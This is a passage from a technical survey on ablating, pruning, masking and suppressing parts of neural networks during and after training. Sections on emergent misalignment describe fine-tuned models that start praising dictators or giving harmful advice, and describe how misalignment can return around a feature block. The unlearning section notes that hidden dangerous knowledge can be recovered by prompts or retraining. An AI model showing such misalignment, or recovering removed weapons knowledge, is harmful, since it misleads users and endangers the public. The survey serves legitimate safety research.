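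The researchers found much the same pattern when they tested every model 50,000 steps after lifting the penalty, so the models suppressed for longer did not do worse merely because they had less time to recover. This looks like a critical learning period. A falling learning rate explained most of the harm from blurred images in Pawlak's experiments, but it is a less likely cause here because the researchers lifted the penalty within the first 100,000 of a planned million steps.

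Ablating the specialised heads in a finished model could not have shown whether their absence early in training helped, harmed or made no difference.

### Masking the signal for copying

Olsson's proposal about induction heads needs a similar test during training. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested it by removing most of the training signal for copying. Their method, HAPAX, leaves the text and the network unchanged but ignores the loss on any token that the model could have predicted by copying. It masks position j if there is an earlier position i where

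(xᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) = (xⱼ₋₁, xⱼ)

In "the red door and the red car", the second "red" does not count towards the loss, because "the red" has already appeared. "Car" does count, because "red car" is new. Tokens excluded from the loss stay in the input, so the model can still use them to predict later ones.

Şahin and colleagues trained two models with 1 billion parameters from scratch on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one normally and one with HAPAX, which masked 31.7% of the tokens. To measure copying, they showed each model a random sequence of tokens, repeated all but the last one, and had the model predict that one. By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66% lower than the normal model's.

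Masking a third of the tokens might have slowed learning in general, so a control run masked the same number of positions at random. After 5,000 steps, the control model repeated random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the normal model and 13.3% for the HAPAX model. The effect therefore came from which tokens HAPAX masked. The control run stopped at 5,000 steps, but the normal model had already learned to copy by then.

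The researchers then gave the models 34 tasks that require a new answer, such as continuing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" with "Cairo". In some tasks the right answer often appears among the examples by chance, so they also ran a version that excluded it from the examples.

| Average accuracy on 34 tasks | Normal model | HAPAX model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary examples | 20.6% | 19.5% |
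| Examples never contain the right answer | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The HAPAX model did about as well as the normal model with ordinary examples, and better when it could not copy the answer from them. Both models began to learn these tasks at about the same point in training. Some of the normal model's apparent ability came from copying. When judging whether a text was positive or negative, the normal model scored 64.6% with ordinary examples and 2.7% when none of them contained the right answer.

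The HAPAX model learned the tasks with far less copying. Its accuracy also fell more gradually than the normal model's when Şahin and colleagues ablated previous-token heads, which supply the first half of the copying mechanism. In the normal model, they could bring accuracy close to zero by ablating just the two strongest of these heads. Post hoc ablation of the normal model alone would therefore suggest that in-context learning is built on the copying mechanism, but a model can learn the tasks without depending so heavily on these heads.

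The main comparison used one random seed for each model. Two more seeds, run on different hardware and at a different numerical precision, showed the same broad pattern, as did a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters. Accuracy was low on many tasks for both models, so the results may not extend to the more complex in-context learning of larger models.

HAPAX also did not remove induction heads completely. One of its 128 heads at some point matched repeated tokens with a score above 80%, compared with 12 heads in the normal model. A stricter version treated similar tokens as identical and masked 52.5% of the text, which reduced random repetition by 89%. On tasks where the right answer was not among the examples, this version averaged 12.8%, below the normal model's 15.1%. It may have needed some copying, or the heavier masking may have removed other useful signal. The experiments show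 that a model can learn these tasks without the sudden appearance of many strong induction heads, but they do not show that it can learn them without any induction heads.

### Suppressing the heads and leaving the signal

Şahin and colleagues had first tried to prevent copying by penalising the attention pattern typical of induction heads, much as Chen and colleagues had penalised attention between related words. When they calculated the penalty on artificial sequences, the pattern disappeared there but survived in ordinary text. When they calculated it on the training text, the pattern weakened everywhere, but the model still learned to repeat random sequences. Its heads picked up the same information by attending to a position next to the usual one.

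In another attempt, on a model with 160 million parameters, the researchers gave new random weights to any head that began to act as an induction head. The model ended up with about three times as many induction heads as a normal model. They also tried resetting the optimiser's stored information about those heads, and training stalled.

The penalty on attention lowered the score for induction heads, but the model had found another way to copy, which only a direct test of copying revealed. HAPAX left the model free to form induction heads, but few developed because copying no longer did much to reduce the loss.

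### Removing a direction during fine-tuning

Experimenters can also suppress part of a model during fine-tuning, after most of its learning is done. Much of this work aims to prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad example starts to behave badly in general. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code may praise dictators in response to questions that have nothing to do with code.

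Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes a chosen direction from the residual stream while the model is being tuned. If h is the residual stream and v is a direction of length 1, the model continues its calculation with

h′ = h − (v · h)v

Removing the direction v = (1, 0) from h = (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). Later components receive zero along v whatever earlier components write there, so writing along v cannot reduce the loss, and training has to reduce it in some other way. The experimenter stops removing the direction once fine-tuning ends. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that this method reduced misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, both tested with the direction restored.

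*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) compares removing a small set of directions at two different times in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The directions are related to the speaker's character. To find them, Nadaf had the untuned model read identical answers after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and after one that described the speaker as careful, then used the differences in the residual stream between the two cases.

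After ordinary fine-tuning on bad examples, 27.7% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced this to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. When Nadaf instead removed the directions from an already fine-tuned model as it answered, misalignment fell by only about 36% (95% confidence interval 17% to 52%). Post hoc ablation alone would have suggested that the directions played a limited part in the misalignment.

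But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, and its score for this narrow behaviour fell from 0.902 to 0. The removal may have stopped the narrow behaviour from generalising, or it may have stopped the model from learning it at all. Nadaf's experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, partly because it measured both the narrow and the general behaviour on the same alignment scale.

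The choice of what to block also mattered. Nadaf tried leaving the directions in the residual stream and preventing weight updates from writing into them. Misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% in an unrestricted run. One possible reason is that the untuned model already has weights that write along these directions, so changes elsewhere can activate them more strongly. However, the two experiments trained different sets of weights, so they are not a clean comparison.

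Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, reports an even larger difference between suppressing features during training and suppressing them afterward. Enkhbayar fine-tuned a small language model on insecure code labelled with warnings such as "DO NOT USE". The model then wrote insecure code in 76.7% of its outputs, almost as often as a model trained without the warnings (83.3%) and far more often than before fine-tuning (16.7%). Enkhbayar then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a layer's activity into thousands of separate features, to look for features linked to this behaviour. Setting four of them to zero during fine-tuning brought the rate to 0%, whereas setting them to zero while the finished model wrote code left it at 88%.

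Enkhbayar attributes the first result to other circuits compensating for the missing features, which would be self-repair. But amplifying the features up to fivefold had no significant effect either, so they may not have caused the behaviour. In that case, fine-tuning itself could have caused the improvement. Enkhbayar reports no comparison with random features to rule this out. The models had at most 3 billion parameters, and the main results are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 outputs per condition. The findings are consistent with Nadaf's but add little to them.

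### Pushing away from a direction

Suppression during training can also make the unwanted behaviour stronger. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned models on bad medical advice while subtracting a fixed amount of a "misalignment persona" direction at every step. They used three random seeds for each model size.

| Misaligned answers | 7-billion-parameter Qwen | 32-billion-parameter Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- |
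| Ordinary fine-tuning | 24.2% | 19.2% |
| Steering away from the persona during fine-tuning | 49.7% | 28.4% |

Steering along random directions did not increase misalignment. Removing the persona direction after training on openly harmful examples cut misaligned answers from 21% to 10%. Someone relying on that result would reasonably have expected suppressing the direction during training to help too.

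Subtracting a fixed amount could backfire. Suppose the training data favour a value of 2 along the direction. If the experimenter always subtracts 4, the model has to produce 6 to end up with 2. When the subtraction stops, the model still produces 6. Projection, the method in the formula above, turns every value into zero, so the model gains nothing by producing a larger one. An existing technique, preventative steering, does the reverse of subtraction by adding the unwanted direction during training, so the model doesn't need to produce it.

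Drake and Eberstadt give a similar explanation but add that the training data matter. They think removing a direction works when the persona is merely a shortcut for learning something like insecure code, whose harm is not stated, but backfires when the data are openly harmful and the persona is part of the solution. Nadaf's projection prevented misalignment even though the narrow task was reckless advice, so the method of removal probably matters too. Nadaf also tuned only a small set of added weights, while Drake and Eberstadt updated every weight in their steering experiments. Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time.

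### Longer training around a block

If a model can eventually work around a block, a short experiment will overstate how well the block works. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, found this when they extended their fine-tuning runs. They used a sparse autoencoder to find 20 features in layer 20 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Strengthening or weakening each feature could cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in a misaligned one. During fine-tuning on bad financial advice, they added this penalty to the loss:

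penalty = λ × average of Σₖ max(0, zₖ − zₖ⁰)²

Here zₖ is the strength of feature k in the model being tuned, and zₖ⁰ is its strength in a frozen copy of the original. The penalty applies only if a feature becomes stronger than it was. (For features that weaken as a model becomes misaligned, the subtraction runs the other way.)

After one pass through the data without the penalty, 40% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21%, and a very strong one to 2.8%, although 12% of answers were then incoherent. Freezing the layers after layer 20 reduced misalignment from 38% to 3% without the extra incoherence. The model still learned to give bad financial advice, the task it was trained on. The same 20 features also worked for other kinds of bad advice and for insecure code. At one penalty setting, misalignment fell by an average of 93% across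 six subjects. On average, the method balanced safety and the trained task better than steering the finished model did.

When Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued training for more passes, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. They tested whether later layers, which the penalty does not reach, had learned to compensate for it by freezing those layers, but misalignment still returned. It disappeared when they replaced layer 20's activity with the original model's at each generated token, so the cause had to be passing through that layer. They then searched again and found other features in the same layer that could produce misalignment. Penalising these along with the original 20 features kept misalignment lower for longer.

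After one pass, the 20 features looked almost essential for misalignment, but with more training the model became misaligned through other features. This is good evidence of compensation through learning.

### When other parts take over

In the two-unit network from the first section, unit 2 took over from unit 1 when training continued, but neither unit changed when the experimenter withheld the example. If both units had been missing, the error would have remained, but training could not have reduced it because there were no weights left to adjust. A network can therefore compensate only if it still receives a training signal for the function and has another way to perform it.

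| Intervention | Training signal for the function | Other route | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singh and colleagues switch off seven of eight heads | Remains | The last head | Full ability, later |
| Şahin and colleagues penalise the induction pattern | Remains | A neighbouring position | Copying survives |
| Şahin and colleagues mask copyable tokens | Mostly gone | All heads available | Much less copying |
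| Chen and colleagues penalise attention to related words | Remains | A less effective strategy | Part of the grammatical ability |
| Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalise 20 features | Remains for bad advice | Other features in the layer | Misalignment returns with longer training |

The last case is less straightforward, because the data taught bad financial advice and general misalignment was a side effect. A model that learns the advice another way won't necessarily become misaligned again. Drake and Eberstadt found something similar when they trained a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code. When they tuned it through a small set of added weights, 3.4% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0.3% when they updated all of its weights. The fully tuned model still learned to write some insecure code. They think that with more weights to change, it could learn the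 code directly and did not need the persona.

Even when another route exists, training may not find it in time, or may settle on a different solution first. Chen and colleagues' models had the same heads after the penalty as before it, but those penalized for too long never developed the usual grammatical attention. More training can also overcome a block, as Ustaomeroglu and Qu found, so a block that holds for one pass through the data can fail over several. An experiment that finds no compensation rules it out only for the amount of training used.

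Withholding a signal avoids much of this problem, because rebuilding the ability by any route would then do little to reduce the loss. Data filtering relies on the same principle. But the protection lasts only while the signal is withheld. If someone continued training the HAPAX model without the mask, copying would again reduce the loss, and the model would still have all the heads it needed to learn copying.

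## Pruning and dropout

Engineers often remove parts of a network for practical reasons, without asking what the parts do. Pruning permanently deletes weights or larger components, usually to make a network smaller and reduce the computation it needs. Dropout switches off random units during training so that the network relies less on any one of them. Both methods also provide evidence about how the timing of a removal matters. For example, researchers have pruned networks before, during and after training and compared the results.

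### Choosing what to delete

The simplest rule is magnitude pruning, which deletes the weights closest to zero. But a small weight can matter a great deal if the output is very sensitive to it. Around 1990, Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, proposed estimating how much the deletion of each weight would raise the loss:

saliency = ½ h w²

Here w is the weight and h is the second derivative of the loss with respect to w, which measures how sharply the loss curves upwards as w changes. A weight of 2 with h = 0.1 has a saliency of 0.2, while a weight of 0.5 with h = 4 has a saliency of 0.5. Magnitude pruning would remove the second weight first, although removing it raises the loss more.

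The formula assumes that training has finished, that the loss is quadratic, and that the damage from separate deletions adds up. The two-unit network from the first section meets the first two conditions but not the third. Its weights ended at 0.7 and 0.3, and h is 2 for both, so the saliencies are 0.49 and 0.09, which are exactly the errors from deleting each unit alone. If the damage added up, deleting both would give an error of 0.58, but it gives 1.

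Le Cun and colleagues tried their method on a network with 2,578 adjustable weights that read handwritten digits. Its estimates were accurate for roughly the first 800 deletions and too low after that. When they retrained the network after pruning, they could delete about 1,500 weights, or 60%, with almost no loss of performance. A later paper, *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, criticised the assumption that deletions do not interact and warned that magnitude pruning often removes the wrong weights.

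Engineers who prune language models often use scores that take less computation. Wanda, a popular method described in *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of the input it receives. Wanda and magnitude pruning are both unstructured, meaning that they delete scattered weights. Structured pruning deletes whole neurons, heads or layers. It speeds up a model more but usually harms it more. *Model Hemorrhage and the Robustness Limits of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models stayed stable when unstructured methods deleted less than 60% of their weights, but collapsed when structured pruning removed about 50%, even with some fine-tuning afterwards.

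### Lottery tickets

A network that can lose most of its weights after training may never have needed them. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018), Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed that a large, randomly initialised network contains a much smaller one that could learn the task equally well when trained on its own. They called this smaller network a winning ticket.

*One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) describes the usual way to find a small subnetwork that can be trained to match the full network's accuracy. A researcher trains the full network, deletes the smallest weights (typically 20% of those left), returns the surviving weights to their starting values and repeats. Sixteen rounds leave about 3% of the weights. In a small network that recognised handwritten digits, accuracy did not drop below the full network's until 2.9% of the weights remained. When Frankle and Carbin kept the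 same connections but gave them new random starting values, accuracy began to drop when 21.1% remained.

The researchers trained the full network first to decide which weights to keep, so the deleted weights may have helped determine which others survived. Although the deleted weights were missing throughout the final training run, this may therefore not be a true example of harmless early removal.

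The original method also failed in larger networks, where researchers had to return the surviving weights to their values from shortly after the start of training, a step called rewinding. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) linked this to how sensitive a network is to the random order of its training examples. If two copies of a network split very early in training and are then trained on the examples in different orders, they can reach quite different solutions. If they split a little later, their solutions are similar enough that the loss stays low along a straight line between the two sets of weights, and pruning with rewinding to that point starts to work.

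In *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, Maene, Li and Moens (2021) used a more stable training method to rewind large networks all the way to their starting weights. But the tickets seemed to return to the same region of solutions that the full network had reached. They concluded that finding these tickets required training the full network first.

Deleting weights before any training is a truer form of early removal. According to the survey *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025), this generally lowers accuracy, although randomly pruned networks sometimes train well. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) contrasts ordinary pruning with dynamic sparse training, which also starts with a small random set of connections but keeps deleting some and growing others. The network stays small, but it can try many more connections than it has at any one time.

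### When to prune during pretraining

In *The Journey Matters*, Jin, Humayun and colleagues (2025) did the most systematic study of when to prune a language model during pretraining, testing 80 combinations of schedule, training length and amount of pruning. Each run had up to three phases. They first trained the model with all its weights, then removed the smallest weights a few at a time, every 100 training steps, and finally continued training the pruned model.

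A schedule that spent 25% of the computing budget on training the full model, 50% on pruning it and 25% on training the pruned model gave the lowest loss or came within 0.01 of it. Pruning from the start was usually worse. Waiting until halfway was also usually worse, especially for models that were to lose 80% of their weights, because they had too little training left to recover. A full-sized model uses more computing per step than a pruned one, so each phase's share of the training steps differs from its share of the computing. When 80% of the weights are eventually removed, the full model trains for only about a tenth of the steps and the final one for about half.

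Jin and colleagues also looked for a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. A standard one, the Chinchilla law, worked for pruned models if they used the average number of weights over the whole of training:

L = A/N̄^α + B/D^β + E

Here N̄ is that average, D is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the results. The predictions were off by 0.016 on average.

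Suppose a model starts with 100 million weights and ends with 20 million. Under the recommended schedule it averages about 40 million over training, so it should reach the same loss as an ordinary model that had 40 million throughout, despite ending at half the size. Like the positional embeddings in the first section, the deleted weights must have helped the model learn, even though the finished model works without them.

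The researchers searched for the best schedule in models with 162 million parameters and checked the effect of average size in models with just over 1 billion, which is small by current standards. Their software only set the deleted weights to zero, so pruning did not reduce the computation used in training.

Engineers face a similar choice when they prune a finished model while training it further. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) warns that deleting everything at once can suddenly destroy knowledge from pretraining, while deleting too slowly keeps disrupting the model as it adapts. Like many others, it uses a schedule that Zhu and Gupta introduced in 2017. If pruning starts from a full model and lasts T steps, the share of weights deleted by step t is

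S(t) = S_final × [1 − (1 − t/T)³]

With a target of 90%, this schedule deletes 52% of the weights in the first quarter of the period and 79% by halfway, then slows down. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) also lengthens the gaps between deletions from 8 training steps to 248, giving the model the most time to adapt when it has the fewest weights left. At a larger scale, *EfficientLLM* (2025), which prunes models as part of pretraining, found that performance kept improving as this stage grew longer, up to 72 billion tokens.

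### Removing parts late or never having them

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) directly compared late removal with early removal in *Small LLMs*. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, pruned about half of it and trained the rest on another 50 billion. They also trained networks with the same structure as the pruned ones, starting from random weights, on either the same 50 billion tokens or all 250 billion. The table gives average accuracy on eight tests.

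| Parts removed (method) | Pruned late, then retrained | From scratch, 50 billion tokens | From scratch, 250 billion tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole layers (Minitron-depth) | 64.4% | 60.7% | 66.2% |
| Width of every layer (Minitron-width) | 66.3% | 59.9% | 67.5% |
| Width and attention heads (FLAP) | 66.5% | 57.7% | 65.1% |
| Scattered weights (Wanda) | 68.1% | 61.6% | 67.2% |

When Xu and colleagues trained pruned models and models that were small from the start on the same 50 billion tokens, the pruned models always did better, so their remaining weights had kept something useful from earlier training. This advantage shrank with heavier pruning and almost disappeared at 81%. A model built with half the layers could also overtake one that lost half its layers late, if it trained on all the data, so it did not need the missing layers to learn what these tests measure.

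Xu and colleagues conclude that a model pruned of scattered weights keeps knowledge that extra training cannot fully replace, while a model pruned of larger components does not. An earlier study of image networks by Zhuang Liu and colleagues found a similar difference. The evidence in Xu's study is fairly thin, since the model pruned with Wanda, which removes scattered weights, beat the longest training from scratch by only 0.9 points. FLAP, which removes larger components, had an advantage of 1.4 points.

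### Spare capacity and missing abilities

If a network still performs well after pruning, the original had spare capacity for the tasks in the test. The pruned network may have lost abilities that nobody tested. Poor performance after pruning is harder to interpret, because the network may still be able to solve a problem but do so less often.

Song and Zheng (2026) separated these possibilities in *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* by giving models up to 2,048 attempts at each maths problem and, in most comparisons, 512 at each coding problem. A problem that a model solves once in 1,000 attempts will usually look impossible after a single attempt, but the model has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 2,048 attempts.

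The main tests used mixture-of-experts models that were pruned without retraining. Each layer of such a model contains many alternative MLPs, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. After losing half its experts, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters kept 92.8% of its single-attempt accuracy, and a GLM model kept 75.8%. With many attempts per problem, though, both solved about as many problems as before pruning. Other kinds of pruning did far more damage, as the table shows.

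| Half removed | Problems solved at least once, relative to the original Qwen model | Relative to the original GLM model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 100.6% | 100.4% |
| MLP neurons | 48.4% | 18.8% |
| Layers | 9.4% | 5.4% |

The comparison favours removing experts, because a model with fewer experts still uses the same number of them for each token, so it does almost as much computation as the original.

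Heavier pruning made correct answers much rarer. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the original Qwen model needed 20 attempts per problem to solve 90% of the problems it ever solved. It needed 22 with half its experts removed and 1,319 with 80% removed. With 80% removed, it still solved 26 of the 29 problems that the original had solved, plus one that the original had not.

With 2,048 attempts, a model could solve an AIME problem by luck. The answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so that many random guesses would include the right one 87% of the time. But badly damaged models did not succeed by guessing. The Qwen model solved no AIME or coding problems with 60% of its layers removed. Lucky guesses are also much less likely in coding, where a program has to pass a set of tests.

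Pruning therefore cannot show that an ability is absent. Song and Zheng point out that a model that fails every attempt might still succeed if given more attempts. Further training might also restore the ability, as it did after Lo and colleagues pruned place-name neurons from models.

### How dropout works

At each training step, the program switches off each unit with probability p, calculates the loss with the units that remain and updates the weights. The next step uses a new random selection. After training, all the units stay on. The next layer would then receive more input than it did in training, so the program multiplies each unit's output by 1 − p. (Modern software usually has the same effect by enlarging the outputs during training.)

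In the two-unit network, suppose training keeps each unit half the time. The average loss is

¼ [(1 − w₁ − w₂)² + (1 − w₁)² + (1 − w₂)² + 1]

The four terms cover the cases where both units are on, only unit 1 is on, only unit 2 is on, and neither is on. The slope for w₁ is zero when (1 − w₁ − w₂) + (1 − w₁) = 0, and the condition for w₂ is the same with the weights swapped. The best weights are therefore 2/3 each.

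| Squared error | Both units on | Unit 1 removed | Unit 2 removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training, weights 0.7 and 0.3 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Dropout, no rescaling | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| Dropout, outputs halved as usual | 1/9 | 4/9 | 4/9 |

Without rescaling, the output is 4/3 with both units and 2/3 with one. Both outputs are 1/3 away from the target of 1, so removing a unit doesn't change the size of the error. Halving the outputs changes them to 2/3 and 1/3, so removing a unit now doubles the error. The network is no longer protected against the removal because it never trained with a single unit at half strength.

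Larger networks need the rescaling. With 100 units, the best weights are 2/101 each, so the output would be almost 2 with every unit on. Halving the weights lowers the output to 0.99, and removing one unit then lowers it only to 0.98. Dropout protects this network against the removal of a unit because it spreads the output over many units, each of which contributes little.

Dropout also makes the units equally important, whatever their starting weights, which ordinary training does not.

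### Training a network to lose layers

Fan, Grave and Joulin (2019), in *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout*, applied the same idea to whole layers. Their method, LayerDrop, skips random layers at each training step. If a model has N layers and an engineer plans to keep r of them, the matching drop rate is

p = 1 − r/N

This gives a drop rate of 0.5 for keeping 8 of 16 layers. Fan and colleagues used 0.2 in their experiments and recommended 0.5 for very small final models.

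After training, they could delete every other layer without any fine-tuning, and the result was better than a small model trained from scratch. Models trained without LayerDrop performed poorly after losing layers. LayerDrop did not weaken the full model either. On a standard set of Wikipedia articles, it lowered the perplexity of a 16-layer model from 18.7 to 18.3. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.)

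The damage from removing a layer after training depends partly on whether the network was trained to work without it. LayerDrop trains a network to work without any of its layers, and developers can use the same principle to train a network to work without a single chosen part.

Dropout and LayerDrop switch off parts of a network at random. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (Ferrao, Mikaelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned which units to switch off. For each input, extra weights scored the units by relevance, and only the top k stayed on. The training loss combined the error of this reduced network with that of the full one. Ferrao and colleagues discarded the extra weights after training, leaving an ordinary transformer.

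The self-ablation experiments used models with about 3 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. An automatic search for the circuit behind the indirect object task found 79 connections in a normal model and between 30 and 70 in the self-ablating ones. Self-ablation also made the models worse at predicting text, raising perplexity from 5.73 to between 6.47 and 6.97.

The smaller circuits suggest that units had become more specialised, whereas dropout encourages units that can replace one another. But a model that does a task worse might also have a smaller circuit, because the search keeps only connections whose removal changes the output enough. Making k smaller also did not consistently shrink the circuit.

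### Dropout in single-pass pretraining

Dropout became popular because it reduces overfitting, where a network memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced it in 2012, turning off half the units at each training step. BERT and GPT-2 used a rate of 10%, and many recent language models use none. A model that sees each text only once has little chance to memorise it. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) suggested using no dropout in the first pass through the data and increasing it in later passes.

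In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) tested whether dropout helps when a model goes through its training data only once. They trained BERT and two sizes of Pythia, the larger with 1.4 billion parameters, at several dropout rates. Models without dropout predicted text better and did better on tests of grammar and question answering. Using dropout for only the first 35% of training also produced a worse model than using none.

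The result may not hold when developers run short of text and train on the same data repeatedly. Overfitting then returns, as *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes. In this setting, *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that hiding random input tokens during training helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. That method hides parts of the text but leaves the network's units on, so it does not test dropout itself.

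Liu and colleagues also tried to change facts stored in the BERT models. One editing method, MEND, was slightly more successful on models trained without dropout, while another, ReFT, worked equally well on both kinds of model. The researchers suggest that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact, so an edit may miss some of them. If so, dropout would also make knowledge harder to remove. However, they did not look for the copies directly.

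### Dropout and self-repair

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which first reported the backup heads in GPT-2 small, suggested that training with dropout had caused them. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) found that self-repair for one head grew as the model was fine-tuned on the indirect object task. It also suggested dropout as the cause, but did not test this.

Self-repair does not require dropout, since the model in *The Hydra Effect* showed self-repair despite being trained without it. Gong and colleagues found signs of backup components in all eight other models they examined, so backups are not unique to GPT-2, although this does not isolate the effect of dropout.

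Dropout might still make self-repair stronger. An informal experiment posted on a forum gives weak evidence for this, using GPT-Neo, a model trained without dropout. On repeated random sequences, four heads in one layer showed the attention pattern of induction heads. Ablating one of them made the model's predictions worse, while ablating the other three made them better. But with the first head already ablated, ablating the other three made predictions even worse, so they had become useful in its absence. The experimenter's impression was that compensation still occurs without dropout, but less. The experiment covered one layer of one model on artificial text, and GPT-Neo differs from GPT-2 in more than dropout.

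A better test would compare models that differ only in their dropout rate. Liu and colleagues have released the models from their experiments, so other researchers could ablate the same kinds of heads in each model and measure how much the remaining components compensate.

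## Removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model

Engineers prune a model to remove weights while keeping its abilities, whereas developers use unlearning to remove an ability and care much less about which weights stay. They worry most about abilities that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, which a model can learn from ordinary text during pretraining. Training the model to refuse requests for such help leaves the knowledge in place, and a cleverly worded prompt or a little further training can bring it out again.

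*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) separates removing a dangerous ability from removing the influence of particular training examples, such as mislabelled ones. A developer can list the mislabelled examples, but has only a sample of the texts that teach a dangerous ability and has to hope that the removal extends to the rest.

### Knowledge that shares weights

Much of the knowledge a model needs to answer a question about a dangerous virus is harmless, such as what a protein is, how infections spread, and how an English sentence continues. The dangerous knowledge is not stored in separate weights. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) makes the general point that models are not organised in a way that makes it easy to remove one ability after training without damaging others.

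Sondej and Yang give an example in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025). Suppose a developer wants a model to forget that the capital of France is Paris. Training can make "Paris" less likely by weakening its link with France, but it can also do so by weakening what the model knows about capitals, or about which words can follow "is". By comparing the weight changes involved, Sondej and Yang estimated that unlearning this fact also unlearns the capital of Spain, 84% as strongly.

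Removing a dangerous fact can also weaken harmless knowledge related to it, as happens even in a single neuron whose output is the weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose a dangerous fact produces the inputs (3, 1, 0) and a harmless fact from the same field produces (3, 0, 1), where the 3 represents what they have in common. Gradient descent lowers the output for the dangerous fact by subtracting a multiple of its inputs from the weights, for instance 0.1 × (3, 1, 0). The output then falls by 1 for the dangerous fact and by 0.9 for the harmless one.

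Now someone trains the neuron on the harmless fact until its output for that fact is back to normal. This takes a change of 0.09 × (3, 0, 1), which also raises the output for the dangerous fact by 0.81. That undoes 81% of the removal, although the training never included the dangerous fact. Sondej and Yang think something similar explains why models recover forgotten facts when they train on other text from the same field, as the unlearned models in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* did.

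### The usual test and the usual method

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced the standard measure of dangerous knowledge and the standard method for removing it. The measure, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has thousands of multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Each has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. To avoid publishing anything dangerous, experts wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to the hazardous material, is closely related to it or forms one component of it. They also withheld 122 biology questions they considered too sensitive. A 7-billion-parameter model scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning, which suggests that the public questions are a reasonable substitute for the more sensitive ones.

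Li and colleagues point out that a high WMDP score does not make a model dangerous, since the model may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. A model that has lost its general abilities will also score 25%, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) warns that low WMDP accuracy alone does not show selective forgetting. Researchers therefore report WMDP accuracy alongside accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.

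The method is called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the model, picks one layer and draws a random vector u of length 1, which stays the same throughout. Training then uses two kinds of text: papers or code related to the dangerous subject, and harmless text from Wikipedia. The loss is

L = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over dangerous tokens + α × average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over harmless tokens

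Here h(t) is the residual stream at the chosen layer for token t, h₀(t) is its value in the frozen copy, c sets how large the misdirected values become, and α sets the weight given to harmless text. The left-hand term pushes h(t) for every dangerous token towards the same large, meaningless value, which later layers process poorly. The right-hand term keeps h(t) close to h₀(t) on harmless text. Training changes only the weights of the chosen layer and the two before it.

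| Accuracy before → after RMU | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zephyr, 7 billion parameters | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi, 34 billion parameters | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

Although Zephyr's overall MMLU score dropped only slightly, the model lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, related subjects that the developer would want to keep. *RippleBench* (2025) measures this kind of damage with about 350,000 questions on topics at increasing distances from the biology questions in WMDP. After one unlearning method, the loss in accuracy shrank smoothly as the topics became less related. Some other methods caused steep losses at every distance.

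Li and colleagues also checked for leftover knowledge by training simple classifiers to read the right answer from the unlearned models' internal activity. These did only slightly better than guessing. An automated search for prompts that would extract the answers to two of the questions also failed. But the researchers accept that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", because it changes just three layers. The later layers keep all their weights but receive useless input.

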